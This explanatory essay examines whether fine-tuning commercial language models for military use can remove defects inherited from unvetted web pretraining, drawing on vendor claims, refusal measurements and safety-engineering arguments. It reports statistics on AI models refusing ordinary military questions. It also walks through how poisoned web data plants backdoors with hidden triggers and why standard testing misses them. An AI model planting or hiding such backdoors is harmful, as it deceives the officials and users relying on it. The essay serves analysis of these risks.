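# Whether defense fine-tuning can remedy unvetted commercial pretraining of language models

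## What are pretraining and fine-tuning, and what would count as a remedy?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It computes each prediction from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training a model means adjusting those numbers. Militaries want such models for work like answering questions about doctrine, summarizing plans and drafting intelligence briefings. Their suppliers seldom build one from scratch. A commercial developer such as Meta or OpenAI first trains a general model on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web, and a defense vendor then trains that model a little further on military material. For example, Scale AI built Defense Llama from Meta's Llama 3.

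Fine-tuning an existing commercial model saves the vendor nearly all the cost of making one, but nobody has fully checked the data used in its pretraining. If harmful material got into that data, by accident or because an adversary put it there, the military model may have inherited the effects. The dispute is over whether the vendor's fine-tuning fixes that, and whether anyone could tell.

### From web text to a military model

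Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pretraining a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, on a schedule of 1.2 million update steps. Pretraining sets every parameter, starting from random values. Grammar, facts, programming languages and bad habits are all encoded in the same parameters, and none of them is stored in a separate place where an engineer could inspect it.

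A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so the developer trains it further, in a stage called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but only for tokens in the answer.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

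Both methods include a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the mathematics of that penalty matters for what follows. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal end point is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each old probability gets multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reward rates every answer to some prompt equally, the factors cancel and the model answers that prompt exactly as before. Real training is messier than the ideal, because all prompts share the same parameters and a lesson about one can spill over to another. But the method aims to change what the comparisons speak to and to leave the rest close to where it was.

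Llama 3 went through six rounds of this, each with SFT followed by DPO. (Meta, on its model card for the first Llama 3 release of April 2024, names SFT and RLHF instead. The later paper reports on Llama 3.1, and its recipe does still train a reward model, which picks the best of several candidate answers to use as training examples.)

The defense vendor then starts from the base model, which may already have been tuned into an assistant by its developer. Fine-tuning here means the vendor's own training of that model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the result is a defense-tuned model. Vendors rarely publish their training methods, but two groups have described theirs in some detail.

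*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team first resumed next-token training on U.S. military publications, a step called continued pretraining, then ran SFT and DPO, updating every parameter throughout. The American company EdgeRunner AI started from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already tuned as an assistant. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports training this model on 1.6 million records, mostly question-and-answer pairs that other language models had written from military documents.

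Some fine-tuning leaves the original parameters untouched. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large grid of weights W₀ and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a square grid with 12,288 numbers on a side holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A, with four numbers on their shorter side, hold about 98,000 in total. Across all of GPT-3, the trainable share can fall to 0.01%. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly. A small addition in the right place can still change the model's behavior a great deal, but whatever pretraining put into W₀ remains there, and the adapter can only counteract it.

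### How small the last stage is

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. Meta says it pretrained Llama 3 on "over 15 trillion tokens", about 300,000 times as many.

The published military projects are similar in size. Park and colleagues had about 107 million tokens of military text for continued pretraining, about 1/140,000 the size of Llama 3's pretraining set. Each change to the model's weights is also smaller. Engineers control the size of these changes with a setting called the learning rate, which the defense projects set well below the rate Meta used in pretraining.

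| Training run | Data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, pretraining | 15.6 trillion tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁵ at its peak |
| Llama 3 405B, SFT | 8,500 to 9,000 steps | 10⁻⁵ |
| SALUTE, continued pretraining | 107 million military tokens, 10 million web tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SALUTE, SFT | 255,000 military examples, plus 939,000 general ones at first and 100,000 later | 3 × 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻⁶ |
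| SALUTE, DPO | 19,000 military pairs, 273,000 general pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 1.6 million records | 10⁻⁶ |

Learning rates don't compare cleanly between models of different sizes, so the table is only a rough comparison. But the low rates have a practical reason. When FitzGerald and colleagues tried higher ones, the model got worse at the military questions it was supposed to be learning. In three otherwise matched runs, its error on a test about infantry and other combat arms was 35% above that of their finished model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 163% above at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 515% above at 10⁻⁵. They also tested the finished model on six general benchmarks to confirm that it had lost little of gpt-oss-20b's general ability. A vendor that wants a base model's abilities has to take the whole model, and has good reason to change it as little as possible.

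Fine-tuning data that makes up one part in 300,000 of the training data could still repair defects from the rest. A few thousand steps of SFT turn a model that continues web pages into one that answers questions, so a small amount of data can change a behavior substantially when it targets that behavior. But nobody knows what data would target a hidden defect, and only experiments can settle whether untargeted training affects it anyway.

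### What "unvetted" means

The word covers three different conditions, and a training set can meet one without the others.

Developers may not disclose the sources of their pretraining data. Meta describes the Llama 3 pretraining data as coming "from publicly available sources". "The Llama 3 Herd of Models", the longer paper, refers to "a variety of data sources" and gives the mix by subject (roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% text in other languages), but doesn't list the sites. A vendor who downloads the model gets its parameters but no list of the sources used to train it.

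A developer can know exactly which sites it collected even though no person has read more than a sliver of the pages. Reading 15 trillion tokens at five tokens a second, without sleep, would take one person about 95,000 years, so developers filter the pages with software instead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed duplicate pages and lines, blocked domains known for adult content or ranked as harmful under its safety standards, counted obscene words, and ran classifiers trained to recognize good text, including one that predicted whether Wikipedia would be likely to cite a given passage. These filters catch junk, but they don't establish who wrote a page or why, and there is no obvious reason they would catch a well-written page with a bad purpose.

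Finally, outsiders may be able to alter the sources. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put up a website. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to enter the periodic copies that model developers download. The estimate is meant to be conservative. Disclosing the sources does not protect against such tampering, because attackers can use a published list to choose their targets.

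Fine-tuning data is usually better on the first and last of these counts. Park and colleagues name the military publishers behind their 8,119 documents, and a stranger can't edit an Army field manual. The advantage on reading is smaller than it looks. The project used language models to score a sample of 15,000 passages for quality, trained a smaller model to predict those scores, and dropped the 15% of the corpus that the smaller model rated lowest.

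### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Critics worry most about defects that someone planted deliberately. In a hypothetical case, an adversary publishes web pages laid out like chat transcripts, in which each user's question contains the nonsense word "velkarin" and each reply is a string of random characters. A developer's software collects these pages along with billions of others, and a model is trained on them. Afterwards, the model answers questions normally but produces gibberish when a question contains "velkarin".

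Placing those pages is data poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change how the trained model behaves. The gibberish is a planted behavior. Because it appears only under a particular condition, it is also a backdoor, and "velkarin" is its trigger. If a tester adds the word to 200 ordinary prompts and gets gibberish from 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. Zhang and colleagues built almost exactly this attack in the laboratory. They counted a reply as gibberish when another language model gave its typical token a probability below 1%. They also ran the same prompts through an unpoisoned model for comparison, since an attack success rate means little if a clean model produces gibberish nearly as often.

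An adversary could use the same method to plant behavior worse than gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also tried backdoors that made a model repeat confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. Some planted behaviors don't need a trigger. In another of their attacks, the model favored one brand of printer over another no matter who asked.

A trigger can be more than an odd word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, treats triggers as conditional patterns of any kind, including long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages. A backdoor triggered by a topic is much harder to find by chance than one triggered by a password, because there is no single suspicious string for a tester to notice.

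### Three things "remedy" could mean

Suppose a vendor takes the model that has the "velkarin" backdoor, fine-tunes it on military manuals, and announces that it is fit for service. The claim that fine-tuning has remedied the problem could mean three things.

A remedy could mean removing the defect. The fine-tuned model would then respond to "velkarin" as a clean model would, however the question is worded, and the defect would not return after the next update. A low attack success rate on one set of prompts is evidence of removal but doesn't prove it, because a slightly different phrasing might still trigger the backdoor.

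A remedy could mean that the backdoor is harmless in the intended use. It is still in the parameters, but nothing in the job will trigger it, or triggering it does little harm. A mechanic who looks up torque settings on a disconnected laptop is unlikely to type "velkarin", and if gibberish did appear, the mechanic would see it and ask again. This kind of remedy depends on the job, so it lapses when the job changes. EdgeRunner's model can run on devices with no network connection, but one of the future uses for which FitzGerald and colleagues estimate costs is a system that runs around the clock and looks for intelligence in social media feeds, where anyone can post a trigger.

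"Remedy" could also mean assurance, which is having evidence and argument good enough to rely on the defect's absence. An official who must approve the system needs this kind of remedy. Safety engineers also bring in traceability here, the requirement that developers document every artifact and track it to its source.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without providing assurance that it is gone. Suppose fine-tuning on the manuals happens to erase the "velkarin" backdoor completely, and the vendor never knew the backdoor existed. The model passed the vendor's tests before fine-tuning because none of them contained the trigger word, and it passes the same tests afterward. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger their poisoned models were no more prone to gibberish than clean ones, and they warn that standard testing might therefore miss such a backdoor. The vendor could try guessing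 the trigger, but even if it is an eight-letter string, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million guesses would cover one in 209,000 of them. The vendor therefore has the same test results as a vendor whose model still has the backdoor, and an official reading them cannot tell the two models apart.

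## What do vendors say defense fine-tuning does?

An official deciding whether to approve a defense-tuned model starts with the vendor's account of it. The best-known account is Scale AI's description of Defense Llama. Scale AI, a San Francisco company with several military contracts, announced the model on November 4, 2024. The Intercept noted that Meta's terms of service had prohibited military uses of Llama until that day.

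Scale AI's announcement *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 for planning military or intelligence operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. Scale says it trained the model on "a vast dataset" that includes military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company offers the model for use in intelligence tools, decision-support systems and command-and-control platforms. On a later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, Scale says it tests such models on benchmarks it created for the Defense Department, but it gives no scores.

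Claims like these are of six kinds, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

| Kind of claim | What Scale says of Defense Llama | What Scale has made public in support |
|---|---|---|
| Military knowledge | Its training makes answers "accurate, meaningful, and relevant" | A mention of tests, without scores |
| Style | It writes in the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | No measurements |
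| Willingness to answer | It answers military questions that commercial models refuse | A demonstration for a reporter |
| Legal compliance | Its training data include humanitarian law and Pentagon policy | No measurements |
| Secure hosting | It runs only in controlled government environments | The name of the platform, Scale Donovan |
| Integrity of the base model | No claim | Nothing |

### Getting the model to answer

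In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained why Scale tuned the model. Commercial developers train their models to refuse questions about warfare, drug use and human trafficking. Tadross thought this sensible for the general public, but approved officials on secure military networks were getting the same refusals. He said an officer in the middle of an exercise will "slam the laptop closed" if told to seek a diplomatic solution. He also thought the chatty, social-media tone of commercial models doesn't inspire confidence in a military reader.

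Scale used supervised fine-tuning on its military and legal material, and reinforcement learning from human feedback to set the tone. The team based many of its examples of preferred answers on the intelligence agencies' existing style guides. In the demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model to recommend a munition for a hardened building near a civilian facility and to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both questions at length, while the other model declined to answer either.

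The fault Tadross describes came from commercial safety training, which developers add on purpose. Scale knew what the unwanted behavior was, could write examples of the behavior it wanted, and could check the result by asking the same questions again. These are about the best conditions fine-tuning could have, and a vendor with an unknown backdoor in its base model has none of them.

Scale has published no refusal rates, but EdgeRunner AI published some in March 2026, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). U.S. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse. The team put them to 31 public models and three military ones. Of the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, while GPT-5 Nano answered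 1.5%.

EdgeRunner reports that its EdgeRunner 20B model, fine-tuned on 1.6 million military records, refused 96.7% of the questions, while the base model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 97.0%. On two larger sets of questions written by language models, the tuned model refused 95.3% and 77.4%, and the base model refused 95.3% and 78.5%.

EdgeRunner measured its model's refusals before and after defense fine-tuning and found them almost unchanged. The training taught military content and did not target refusals. EdgeRunner had kept the learning rate low to preserve the base model's abilities, and this apparently preserved its refusals too. The result may not extend to backdoors, because refusing is a conspicuous behavior that developers deliberately train into a model, and a covert behavior might be weaker or stronger. But it does show that training on a large amount of military text doesn't remove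 every behavior the vendor doesn't want.

A third EdgeRunner model, tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions. The paper gives no matching score for the untuned Mistral model, so the tuning may explain this rate, or the base model may already have refused less often.

The team then altered EdgeRunner 20B's weights directly to suppress the refusals, at several strengths, and measured what this cost in accuracy.

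| Veterans' questions answered | Average change in score, military tests | Average change in score, general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (strongest setting) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Reducing refusals modestly did little harm to the model's performance, but removing nearly all of them did a lot. At the strongest setting, the model became much less accurate and answered fewer questions. The team examined the altered model's new errors and found no pattern except that its reasoning was "simply wrong more often". The refusals shared parameters with abilities the team wanted to keep.

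FitzGerald and colleagues call losses of 10% to 30% unacceptable and conclude that the long-term answer is to design a military model "from the ground up". They mean complete post-training, and perhaps continued pretraining, without the safety data that teaches a model to refuse legitimate military questions, though they would keep many other safety behaviors. The recommendation suits EdgeRunner, which sells specialized military models, but the evidence reflects poorly on its own product. Both complete post-training and continued pretraining start from an already pretrained model, so a vendor could follow the advice in full and still build on a model trained on unvetted web text.

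Anthropic makes a similar promise about refusals for Claude Gov, a set of models for U.S. national security agencies that it introduced in June 2025. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company says the models better understand defense documents, important languages and cybersecurity data, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It doesn't give a refusal rate or explain how it made the models.

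### Teaching it military subjects

The clearest public evidence that fine-tuning adds military knowledge comes from the Army. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe three generations of TRACLM, a model they built at the Army Futures Command's research and analysis center. They collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens. For the third generation, they used another language model to turn these publications into roughly 500,000 questions and answers, then added 300,000 general ones. They used the combined set to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI.

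TRACLM, a language model fine-tuned for the Army, correctly answered 69.9% of 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses, including some at West Point. Mistral's own assistant version of the same base model got 60.8%, so the Army fine-tuning seems to have added about nine points. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 72.9% with no Army tuning, so choosing a different base model raised the score more than fine-tuning did. TRACLM did have the best average across five Army tests and two general ones, at 69.2 against 63.1 for Llama 3. Some of the course questions came from online study guides, and models trained on web data may have seen them before.

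EdgeRunner makes a stronger claim for EdgeRunner 20B, that it matches GPT-5 on military tasks. In the company's 2025 paper, FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two models on four private tests at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner's model had significantly fewer errors in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly more in two. The other seven count as ties, but some of those are weak evidence of parity. On the cyber operations test at medium effort, the EdgeRunner model's error was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but with only 142 questions the difference could have been chance. The general military test had 5,000 questions and could detect smaller differences. The EdgeRunner model's error on that test was about 5% lower at medium effort, but GPT-5 did better at low effort.

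Another language model graded the answers. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons but invites U.S. service members and civil servants to request an audit. The evaluation is respectable evidence of military knowledge, but it has no bearing on whether gpt-oss-20b contained anything it shouldn't.

Scale's website advertised Defense Llama with an example in which a hypothetical user asked which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with as little collateral damage as possible. The model recommended three bombs of between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept showed the answer to specialists, who all judged it useless.

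Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found that the answer gave the wrong warhead version for two of the weapons and referred to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that isn't in the U.S. arsenal. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the answer "completely fails" at choosing a weapon that would spare civilians, and that anyone who proposed using such a model for the job would be laughed out of the room. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, objected to the question as well, because it assumes a JDAM without explanation and leaves out what the building is and where it stands.

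Scale replied that the image was only meant to show that a customized model "can respond to military-focused questions", and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as output from the deployed product. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". The company has a point, because the specialists judged an advertisement, and nobody can infer the real model's error rate from that. In the live demonstration for DefenseScoop, the answer to a similar question included the target's hardness and its distance from civilian facilities, which is closer to what the specialists wanted. But Scale itself chose the advertisement, and it has published no scores that would help outsiders judge the model better.

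Jenzen-Jones's complaint also illustrates a drawback of tuning a model to answer. A human expert would have pushed back on that question, but Scale had tuned its model to push back less. The commercial model in the demonstration was unhelpful, but it didn't recommend the wrong warhead.

The claim about law has the same weakness. Scale says the training data include humanitarian law. That would help the model discuss the subject, but applying the law to a particular strike is a different ability, and Scale has published no test of it. Jessica Dorsey, who studies automated warfare at Utrecht University's law school, told The Intercept that using the model as advertised seemed to bypass the attack planners' legal duties.

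### Secure hosting and the base model

Vendors' claims about hosting are stronger because a customer can check them by inspecting the network, without having to interpret the model's parameters. Defense Llama runs only inside government-controlled environments, and EdgeRunner's model can run on a laptop with no network connection. Ruiz and Sell argue that an Army-hosted model lowers the risk of classified material leaking into commercial systems. But secure hosting only controls who can reach the model and where its output goes. If the weights already contain a backdoor, the vendor brings it onto the classified network with the model.

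Scale makes no public claim about the integrity of Llama 3's pretraining. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, which is a claim about how the models behave in tests. Ruiz and Sell chose the base model for their first TRACLM partly because it came from a "reputable source", which is a sensible criterion but offers little assurance.

IBM and its partner Janes, a publisher of defense intelligence, come closest to addressing the pretraining data. In October 2025 IBM (2025) announced a Defense Model built on its own Granite models and trained on military doctrine and data from Janes. In DefenseScoop's *A first look at IBM’s new large language model* (2025), Ben Conklin, who leads innovation at Janes, called IBM one of the only producers that "can identify all the data that went into" a model. He said Janes could therefore add its own data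 and "keep that integrity intact".

This claim is about the base model, and IBM is well placed to make it because IBM trained that model. But a list of sources doesn't show that anyone read the pages or that nobody tampered with them. DefenseScoop also reports that both companies said the model was not trained from the outset on the internet but on information vetted by people at Janes. By Conklin's account, Granite existed before the Janes data was added, so Janes can't have vetted Granite's pretraining data. The model also looks up current facts in a separate Janes database when it answers, which should make it more accurate about equipment but doesn't change the base model.

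### From one tuned model to many

Scale still seems to offer Defense Llama. The product page now uses the more general name "custom LLMs for defense" but still lists Llama 3 as the base. On a public-sector page from May 2026, Scale invites customers to use "pre-existing models like Defense Llama". The number of users is not public. In 2024 Tadross mentioned some users in combatant commands but declined to name the units or the networks.

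Scale AI's military business has grown well beyond one model. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported a $500 million contract on May 6, 2026. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, explains that the Pentagon's AI office raised the maximum value of an existing agreement from $100 million to $500 million, and that military organizations can each start projects under it without a new competition. Kathryn Harris, who heads Scale's defense business, doesn't mention Defense Llama, but she lists a platform on which government staff can fine-tune and deploy models themselves on classified networks. If the platform becomes widely used, many small teams will produce defense-tuned models, and each team will have to decide how far to trust its base model.

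The Pentagon may also let commercial developers tune their models on classified material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a March 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a plan to copy companies' models into accredited data centers and train them there. Until now, the models could use classified documents to answer questions but were not trained on them. The Pentagon would own the data, company staff would rarely see it, and officials would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The report relies on one unnamed defense official and describes plans still under discussion. This training would put secrets into the weights, which the model might later reveal, and it would still start from a commercial model.

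Much of the department's AI may involve no defense fine-tuning. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that on May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Scale isn't one of the eight companies. The official release, the US Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, doesn't mention fine-tuning or training data.

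Anthropic's absence has to do with its terms of use. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in March after a disagreement over its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute was about what the customer could do with the model, although an engineer might take "supply-chain risk" to refer to what went into it.

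### The vendors' best case

The vendors' arguments are stronger together than separately. The model runs on a closed network, so a stranger can't simply type a trigger into it or collect what it writes. The vendor has tested it on the work it will do, and a person reads its answer before anyone acts on it. Vanessa Hunt of IBM told DefenseScoop that the company in no way expects its model to replace "the human element of decision-making". Tadross adds that militaries also take a risk by going without the technology, and he thinks that risk is greater.

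On this view, it is enough to prove that an inherited defect would be harmless in the intended use, without proving that the base model is clean. This is persuasive when the model summarizes manuals for an analyst who knows them well. Safety engineers object that an untraceable component can't support a safety case, whatever surrounds it, but that may seem fussy for such a job.

The case is weaker for more serious jobs. A model connected to intelligence feeds reads text written by outsiders, even on a closed network. Tests on military questions show how the model behaves when no trigger is present. Human review depends on the reviewer, and Jenzen-Jones warned that the advertised airstrike answer contained errors a nonspecialist "is less likely to question". Scale's Tadross told DefenseScoop that he expects such models to leave fewer people at headquarters pulling information together, and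 to let those who remain decide "quite a bit faster". That would also weaken review, because some of the people no longer doing that work might have noticed a bad answer.

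## Why do safety engineers say a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's defects?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the trouble starts with the model itself, while the vendors' best case is about what surrounds it. In October 2024, a few weeks before Scale AI announced Defense Llama, she set out her reasons with Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal.

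Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make a five-step argument about fine-tuning in a short section near the end of *Mind the Gap*. Most of the paper is about a different danger, that personal data in commercial models could help an adversary find and target people.

1. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability, so that whoever approves a system knows that nobody compromised it during development.
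2. Commercial models lack traceability, both for their training data and for the people who worked on them.
3. Poisoning data from the web is practical.
4. Attackers can bypass fine-tuning and guardrails, so a customer can't rely on either to make up for the base model.
5. Militaries may therefore need to keep their models separate from commercial ones.

The safety engineers themselves use the word "may". They ask governments to assess whether it is feasible to build models without commercial sources. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak training data to someone who studies their outputs.

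These steps support the conclusion that nobody can show a base model's defect is gone after fine-tuning much better than they support the stronger conclusion that the defect is still there.

### What traceability demands

Khlaaf and colleagues ask for traceability of every artifact in development and manufacturing. Developers of aviation software, for example, link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check the code, so an inspector can find out why any piece is there. For a language model, the artifacts would include the web pages in the training data, the software that filtered them, each saved version of the weights, and the human judgments used in preference training.

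The paper is particularly good on the people involved in training. Those who wrote the example answers, scored pairs of answers, cleaned the data or maintained the training software could all have done damage, on purpose or through carelessness. Debates about human control of military AI usually concern the operator who oversees a decision instead. A rater could reward bad answers on one subject, and a vendor who downloads Llama 3 gets no list of its raters. Someone with access to the training software could manipulate a model just by changing the order in which it sees its examples.

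In safety engineering, the person who wants to install a part has to show that it is good enough, so a missing record counts against a system even when nobody knows of a defect. Suppose an aircraft mechanic has two bolts that look identical, one with papers that identify the factory, the batch of steel and the strength tests on that batch, and one from a drawer with no papers. The bolt from the drawer may be sound, but the mechanic can't judge steel by looking at it, and testing the bolt to breaking point would destroy it, so the mechanic rejects it.

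Records also matter after approval. If the steelmaker later finds a fault in one batch, the airline can locate every bolt made from it. Suppose someone discovers next year that an adversary poisoned a group of websites in 2023. A vendor that tuned Llama 3 would have to ask Meta whether it had collected those pages, and could not check the answer. Every other vendor that started from Llama 3 would have the same problem. INSS (2026), a memorandum on data poisoning from an Israeli security institute, classes such supply-chain weaknesses as a "One-to-Many Risk".

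Even if a vendor carefully documents the military manuals it uses for fine-tuning, it still has no record of the base model's pretraining data. The fine-tuned model is therefore certain to inherit that gap, but it inherits a planted behavior only if someone planted one and it survived fine-tuning.

Khlaaf and colleagues overstate what traceability can do when they write that it can "guarantee that no aspect of the development pipeline is compromised". Even a perfect record of the pipeline wouldn't show that anyone had checked the pages used for training, just as IBM's list of sources doesn't.

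### How well the steps hold up

The first step is sound for critical systems but too broad as a general rule. Khlaaf and colleagues want traceability for any military use of AI, but armed forces run plenty of ordinary commercial software without complete development records, and that seems reasonable for drafting routine email. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers both development and use, tells developers to set up ways to document the source and attributes of training data before they build or fine-tune a model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Issues Generative AI Guidance*. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on its own manuals can easily document them, but for the base model's training data it could often only repeat Meta's phrase "publicly available sources".

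That phrase is good evidence for the second step, at least for Llama 3. But Janes, an IBM partner, says IBM can identify all the data used to train its Granite models. If so, Granite is easier to trace than Llama, even though both are commercial. A military model pretrained on an unrecorded scrape of the web would have the same problem as Llama. The argument therefore supports choosing documented models over undocumented ones, which is only roughly the same as choosing military models over commercial ones.

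For the third step, Khlaaf and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others on ways to guarantee that malicious examples end up in web-scale datasets. An example in the dataset still has to get past the developer's filters and then change what the model learns. Khlaaf and colleagues don't cite a case of an adversary doing this to a model that a military uses, but their point about traceability requires only a credible way for tampering to happen.

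The fourth step has the weakest support. Khlaaf and colleagues write that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models, and that attackers could therefore bypass "any fine-tuning or guardrails". The work they cite, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), is about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it was meant to refuse. Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that jailbreak a model when added to a request, and found that strings developed on some models also worked on others. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that such an attack is always possible or works on every model.

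The claim that a model can be jailbroken is different from the claim that it inherits defects. A jailbreaker attacks a finished model through its prompts, which can work even if nobody tampered with the training data. Someone who plants a backdoor acts before or during training and may never have access to the finished system. A model can have either weakness without the other. Khlaaf and colleagues call hidden planted behaviors "sleeper agents" and cite only a model repository on the website Hugging Face for them.

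Jailbreak research offers some indirect evidence. If a short string can bring back an answer that a developer trained a model to refuse, then the training suppressed the answer without erasing it. That makes it more plausible that other behaviors also survive later training. But the analogy with refusals is not conclusive for backdoors. Other researchers have tested persistence directly by planting behaviors in models and then training those models on clean data.

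The steps fit together in a simple product:

P(planted behavior in the tuned model) = P(someone planted it in the base model) × P(it survives tuning, if planted).

Better records would help an official estimate the first probability on the right-hand side, and experiments on later training are relevant to the second. Khlaaf and colleagues give good reasons to think the first isn't zero, but they don't give a number for either. An official who needs the product to be very small can't show that it is from the information these researchers or the vendors provide.

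### How small is small enough?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody has properly decided how much risk from military AI is acceptable. They distinguish risk tolerance, how much risk a society or individual will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. They take these ideas from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

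In this tradition, society settles on a risk tolerance, engineers derive a threshold from it, and the developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term and changed its meaning. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, the company sets a robustness target on the basis of a safety case, whereas a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set beforehand.

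Khlaaf and West give Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) as an example of a usable threshold. Engineers use SILs to rate protective functions such as emergency shutdowns.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

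"On demand" means when the function has to work. Suppose a boiler would overheat dangerously once a year without protection, and the public will tolerate one such accident in 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, or 0.02%, which is SIL 3.

Khlaaf and West don't assign a level to any language model, and it isn't obvious how anyone would. A chatbot that answers questions about doctrine isn't a shutdown valve, and most of its wrong answers are not accidents. Backdoors fit the table even less well. Take the "velkarin" backdoor from earlier, which worked on 95% of prompts containing the trigger. If the word turned up by chance in one prompt per million, the backdoor would cause a failure on about 0.0001% of prompts, which is better than the SIL 4 range. Once an adversary can insert the word at will, the failure rate on those prompts is 95%, far worse than SIL 1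 allows. The model is the same in both cases, so an average failure rate tells an official little unless it comes with an assumption about who can reach the input. (How many tests it would take to show that a model meets such a threshold is a further problem.)

Ordinary software has a similar difficulty, because a programming mistake usually causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers therefore don't judge critical software by failure rates alone. They also examine its development process, which is partly why they care so much about traceability.

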